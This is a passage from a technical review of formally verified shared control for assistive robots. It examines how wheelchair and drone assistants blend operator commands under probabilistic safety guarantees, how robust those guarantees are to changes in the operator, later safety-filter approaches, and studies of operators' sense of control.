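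The number of moving obstacles limits the approach more than the size of the room does. In 2017, Jansen and colleagues added a second obstacle to the 8×8 grid, which increased the model from 2,304 to 82,944 states and from 36,864 to more than 5.3 million transitions. Their program ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes. Each additional obstacle multiplies the number of states, because each state records the position of every obstacle. The journal paper does not include this case. Judging by the number of transitions per state, which Cubuktepe and colleagues list in the preprint, even the 20×20 grid has only one moving obstacle.

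### The drone mission

In the AMASE experiment, a drone has to repeatedly visit three regions in turn while avoiding two restricted zones and two enemy aircraft. The model has 15,625 states, or 25 × 25 × 25, which would fit a coarse map with 25 positions for each of the three aircraft.

The specification again requires a success probability of 0.7 for reaching the next region safely. Cubuktepe and colleagues write that the human strategy "violates the specification with a probability of 0.496". The strategy falls well short of 0.7 whether this number is the probability of failure or of success. The greedy method found a solution in 481 seconds with a maximal deviation of 0.418, while the new method took 749 seconds and reduced the deviation to 0.038. When they raised the required probability to 0.9, the greedy method had found no solution after 45 rounds and an hour of computation. The new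 method found one in 780 seconds, with a deviation of 0.093.

They then added a limit on the expected time until the drone reaches the next region. The table shows the smallest deviation that the new method found:

| Required success | No time limit | 80 time steps | 40 time steps | 20 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.126 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0.598 |

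For this operator, speed requires far more intervention than safety. With a limit of 40 time steps, raising the required probability of success from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the deviation by only 0.037. Halving the time limit to 20 at least triples the deviation. At a deviation of 0.598, the drone will often act differently than the operator would have in some states, so a designer might prefer to relax the time limit.

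### Trying out the finished assistant

All of these figures are calculated on models, with the learned strategy in place of the person. Only the 2017 paper describes a test in which a person used the finished assistant. Jansen and colleagues asked the participant whose results they report to steer the wheelchair again, this time with blending. They observed that the assistant mostly corrected deliberately bad commands, but they do not say how many runs there were or how often the participant reached the target. The proof does not cover such commands, because they depart from the learned strategy. Jansen and colleagues also simulated the blended strategy, with the learned strategy in the operator's place, and the wheelchair avoided a crash in roughly 70% of runs. This result confirms the calculation but does not test whether the learned strategy resembles the person.

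The journal paper reports no trial of the finished assistant for either the wheelchair or the drone, and neither it nor the preprint reports an experiment with a physical robot. The detailed results come from a single human strategy in each scenario, so it is unclear how much they would vary between operators. The only evidence on this is a test in the preprint with artificially altered strategies. The authors also did not ask participants whether they were satisfied with the assistance or felt in control, although people's preference for keeping control is their main reason for making the deviation small.

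## Does the guarantee hold for a real operator?

The proof assumes that the operator's commands follow the human strategy σh, regardless of what happened earlier in the run or how the robot responded to earlier commands. Real people are unlikely to behave this way. Someone who has decided to pass the vacuum cleaner on the left will probably keep to the left, whereas σh draws a new action at every step. People also improve with practice, and they may resist software that overrides them or pay less attention because they trust it to prevent accidents.

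Cubuktepe and colleagues admit in the critique at the end of the journal paper that they assumed the operator's commands are consistent throughout the run, which implies that the operator does not adapt to the assistance. They explain in the preprint that "consistent" also means that the operator issues every command to satisfy the specification. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) points out that a formal model requires its designers to state their assumptions about the human explicitly. The shared control papers state theirs, so readers can work out what happens when those assumptions are false.

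### When the operator changes and the software does not

In the five-state model, the limit on the risk is 0.21, and the modelled operator tosses a fair coin between the risky actions (a and c) and the safer ones (b and d). If the operator and the autonomy protocol have equal weight, the autonomy strategy chooses the risky actions with probability 0.083. Neither paper calculates the risk for a different operator with the same autonomy strategy, but their numbers are enough to do so:

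| Operator's probability of risky actions | Blended probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.241 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 (modelled) | 0.291 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 | 0.341 | 0.219 |
| 0.917 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.258 |

The risk exceeds the limit even if the operator is only slightly bolder than modeled. The row for 0.917 describes an operator who notices that the robot takes the risky actions less often than before, and chooses them more often until the robot takes them half the time again. This cancels the assistance, and the risk returns to 0.25. If the operator always picks the risky actions, the autonomy protocol still lowers the risk, which would be 0.36 without it, but the guarantee no longer holds.

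The optimisation leaves no safety margin. In this model, any blended strategy with a risk below the 0.21 limit can still move a little closer to the operator's, so the best solution has a risk of exactly 0.21.

If the operator's probability of choosing an action changes, the blended probability changes by b(s) times as much, where b(s) is the operator's weight in state s. Giving the operator a low weight in dangerous states, as Cubuktepe and colleagues did in their experiments, therefore also limits the harm from a wrong model of the operator. But small changes add up over a run. On the 8×8 grid, changes of at most 0.031 were enough for the wheelchair to meet its specification, and the opposite changes would undo the improvement. If the operator's weight were 0.5 in every state, shifts of at most 0.062 in the operator's own probabilities would undo it, provided that no probability had to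 fall below zero. Errors of that size are hard to rule out when the recordings contain no data for most states.

### The cost of covering more operators

A designer could require the limit to hold for a whole range of operators. In the five-state model, the boldest operator in the range causes the highest risk, so it is enough to cover that one. The autonomy protocol offers the most protection if it never chooses a risky action. The operator's weight can then be at most 0.291 divided by the boldest operator's probability of choosing one. The last two columns show what this means for the coin-tosser:

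| Boldest operator covered | Highest operator weight | Maximal deviation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.209 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.257 | 0.201 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.318 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.354 | 0.184 |

The last row covers every possible operator, including one who adapts to the assistance or deliberately gives bad commands, but it halves the operator's weight. The coin-tosser, who did not need the extra protection, also gets a robot that behaves less like them. Covering operators up to 0.6 reduces the weight much less, so a designer who has some idea of how much people vary could choose a level of coverage in between.

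### The preprint's test with altered strategies

Cubuktepe and colleagues did study changes in the operator, in a test that they left out of the accepted journal text. In the preprint, Cubuktepe and colleagues altered the drone operator's learned strategy by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 for each action, and then ran the bisection again for each altered strategy:

| Largest alteration | Change in assistant (success 0.7) | Change in assistant (success 0.9) | Deviation from operator (0.7) | Deviation from operator (0.9) |
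|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.270 | 0.032 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.345 | 0.036 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.534 | 0.037 | 0.101 |

They conclude that the deviation depends mainly on the required probability of success and very little on the operator, which is encouraging for a designer who computes a separate assistant for each person.

The meaning of the "change in assistant" columns is not entirely clear. According to the text, they compare the autonomy protocols for the original and altered operators, but according to the caption, they compare the repaired strategy with the human strategy. The numbers would also fit a comparison between the two blended strategies. Those strategies can differ by at most the size of the alteration plus each one's deviation from its operator. For the smallest alteration, that limit is 0.1 + 0.038 + 0.032, or exactly 0.170. If the weights stay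 the same, the autonomy strategy must change here by at least as much as the blended one, so the assistant changes more than the operator did whether the columns compare autonomy protocols or blended strategies.

The test does not show how an existing assistant performs when the operator changes, because the authors computed a new assistant each time. They could have tested this with little extra work by blending the original autonomy strategy with each altered human strategy and having the model checker calculate the probability of success.

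### The remedies that the authors propose

In the journal paper, Cubuktepe and colleagues plan to use additional information, such as the task specification, to handle inconsistent commands. They also suggest transfer learning, so that the system could apply what it learned in one scenario to a new one instead of learning the human strategy from scratch.

Cubuktepe later worked on learning with task specifications, though for a different purpose. Djeumou, Ellis and Cubuktepe (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, study a robot that learns from an expert's demonstrations but may see less of its surroundings than the expert did. They add temporal logic specifications to inverse reinforcement learning to steer the robot towards behaviour that accomplishes the task. The specifications let the robot learn more from the same data and partly make up for its limited view. *Task-Guided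 Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) reports that robots trained this way perform about as well as the expert.

The robot in this work needs a good strategy, while shared control needs an accurate prediction of what a person will do, including their mistakes. By assumption, the human strategy violates the specification, so a learning method that forced it to comply would make the operator look safer than they are. A specification could still help identify what the operator is trying to do, but neither it nor transfer learning would show how the operator reacts to assistance. That requires recordings made while the assistance is on. The preprint suggests collecting more commands to refine the human strategy, but only before blending begins.

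### Later approaches

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) takes another approach to unpredictable operators, replacing the probabilities in σh with a set of allowed behaviours. The operator is a driver following another car, simulated in ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, remember and decide. A learning algorithm gives the simulated driver sequences of distances to the car in front and records the responses. From these it builds an automaton, a model with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The automaton has 13 states and 52 transitions.

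The tool UPPAAL then treats driving as a game between the software and everything the software does not control, including the driver. It searches for a strategy that keeps the car behind the one in front whatever the other side does. The resulting controller accepts the driver's acceleration when there is no danger, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high.

This approach uses no probabilities, so it cannot get them wrong, but its guarantee holds only if the human behaves as the automaton allows. The automaton here is deterministic and gives exactly one response to each sequence of distances, so the behaviours the model allows include many variations in traffic and sensor errors but very little variation in the driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest learning probabilistic or non-deterministic automata to capture differences between people. They also propose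 feeding failures back into the learning process, but they had not yet done this in the case study, and they have not tested the controller with real drivers.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, do without a model of the operator's intentions altogether. They object that methods which need to know the operator's behaviour in advance are less reliable for groups of people with different aims and skills, and this applies to σh too. Their software is a safety filter for a racing simulator. A neural network learns a function Q(x, u), which estimates how close the car will come to leaving the track or hitting another car if it applies control u in situation x and then drives as safely as possible. V(x) is the highest value that any control can achieve. At each moment, the filter applies the control closest to the driver's own that satisfies

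Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The car can lose only a limited share of its remaining safety margin in one step, whoever is driving. Like the shared control papers, Oh and colleagues look for the smallest change that is safe enough, but they measure it from the command that the driver has just given.

Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people, of whom 29 used it, 29 used a filter that takes over completely at the last moment, and 25 had no help. With the new filter there were almost no failures, significantly fewer than without help. Collisions alone also fell, but not significantly. This is much stronger evidence about real people than the trial of the wheelchair assistant, which had one participant. But the formal guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, which they did not set out to verify. They also warn that drivers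 may come to rely on the filter too much.

Both approaches are meant to rule out unsafe states entirely, which is often impossible when the surroundings are random. In the five-state model, even the safest strategy reaches the bad state with probability 0.16. No strategy therefore wins a game that treats chance as an opponent, and no action satisfies a filter that requires permanent safety. Jansen and his co-authors can still guarantee a limit of 0.21 on this probability, but they have to predict the operator's behavior to do so.

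*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) addresses the opposite danger, that the assistance is faulty. Some systems decide how much to help by monitoring the operator's state, such as their workload. Uzun and Yildiz point out that faulty assistance also changes these measurements, so the system may adapt to the fault instead of counteracting it. The same problem could arise if a designer kept updating σh while the assistant was running.

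They therefore simulate the pilot and aircraft without assistance alongside the real flight, and use the simulation as a reference. A filter based on barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe region, keeps the pilot's workload and the aircraft's motion close to this reference. Setting the assistance to zero always satisfies the filter's constraints. In simulations of an F-16 without the filter, four kinds of fault increased the error in following the desired pitch by 8 to 77% compared with the pilot alone. The filter limited the increase to at most 11%. It also made good assistance less useful, so that the assistance reduced the error by 13% instead of 30%.

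This method relies even more heavily on a model of the human, because the reference comes from a fixed linear equation for the pilot. It limits workload but not the risk of a crash, and no real pilots took part. Its fallback, switching off the assistance, would not work for the wheelchair because the operator alone violates the specification.

### Do operators want a small deviation?

Cubuktepe and colleagues base their view that people like to stay in control on the 2012 study of people with spinal cord injuries. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes that study as a three-week comparison of fully manual control with full autonomy. Participants were more satisfied with manual control on average, although it took more effort. This comparison does not show how they would have felt about blending.

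Collier and colleagues tested intermediate levels of assistance as well as the extremes. They had 24 people steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick while software contributed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the direction of movement. As the software's share rose, the arm took shorter paths but participants felt less in control. Path length and sense of control had a correlation of 0.52. But some trials with a lot of assistance combined a nearly optimal path with an acceptable sense of control.

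When participants could set the software's share themselves, it averaged about 50% in just over half of the trials. But the dial started at 50%, and in two thirds of the trials nobody touched it during the task, so this may be weak evidence of what they wanted. Collier and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to people with disabilities, the wheelchair's intended users.

The racing study more directly supports the authors' objection to switching. The last-moment filter effectively switches control from the driver to the software. The new filter intervened during 30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the last-moment filter, but its average correction was much smaller. Oh and colleagues found that drivers felt significantly more in control with the new filter and were more satisfied. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of drivers without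 help, but the study had fewer than 30 people per group and could have missed a modest difference.

A small maximal deviation does not ensure this kind of experience. Collier and colleagues suggest that people compare what they commanded with what the robot then does, and propose the angle between the two as a measure that software could monitor. Maximal deviation instead compares how often the robot takes each action with how often the operator would have taken it. In the five-state model, it is 0.209 whether the operator's weight is 0, 0.5 or 0.58, the highest possible. At a weight of 0, the robot ignores every command and only imitates the operator's habits, so half of its actions differ from what the coin-tosser has just commanded. That share falls to a quarter at a weight of 0.5 and to about 21% at 0.58. A designer who wants people to feel in control should therefore also make the operator's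 weight as high as the specification allows, as Jansen and colleagues do in generalised blending.
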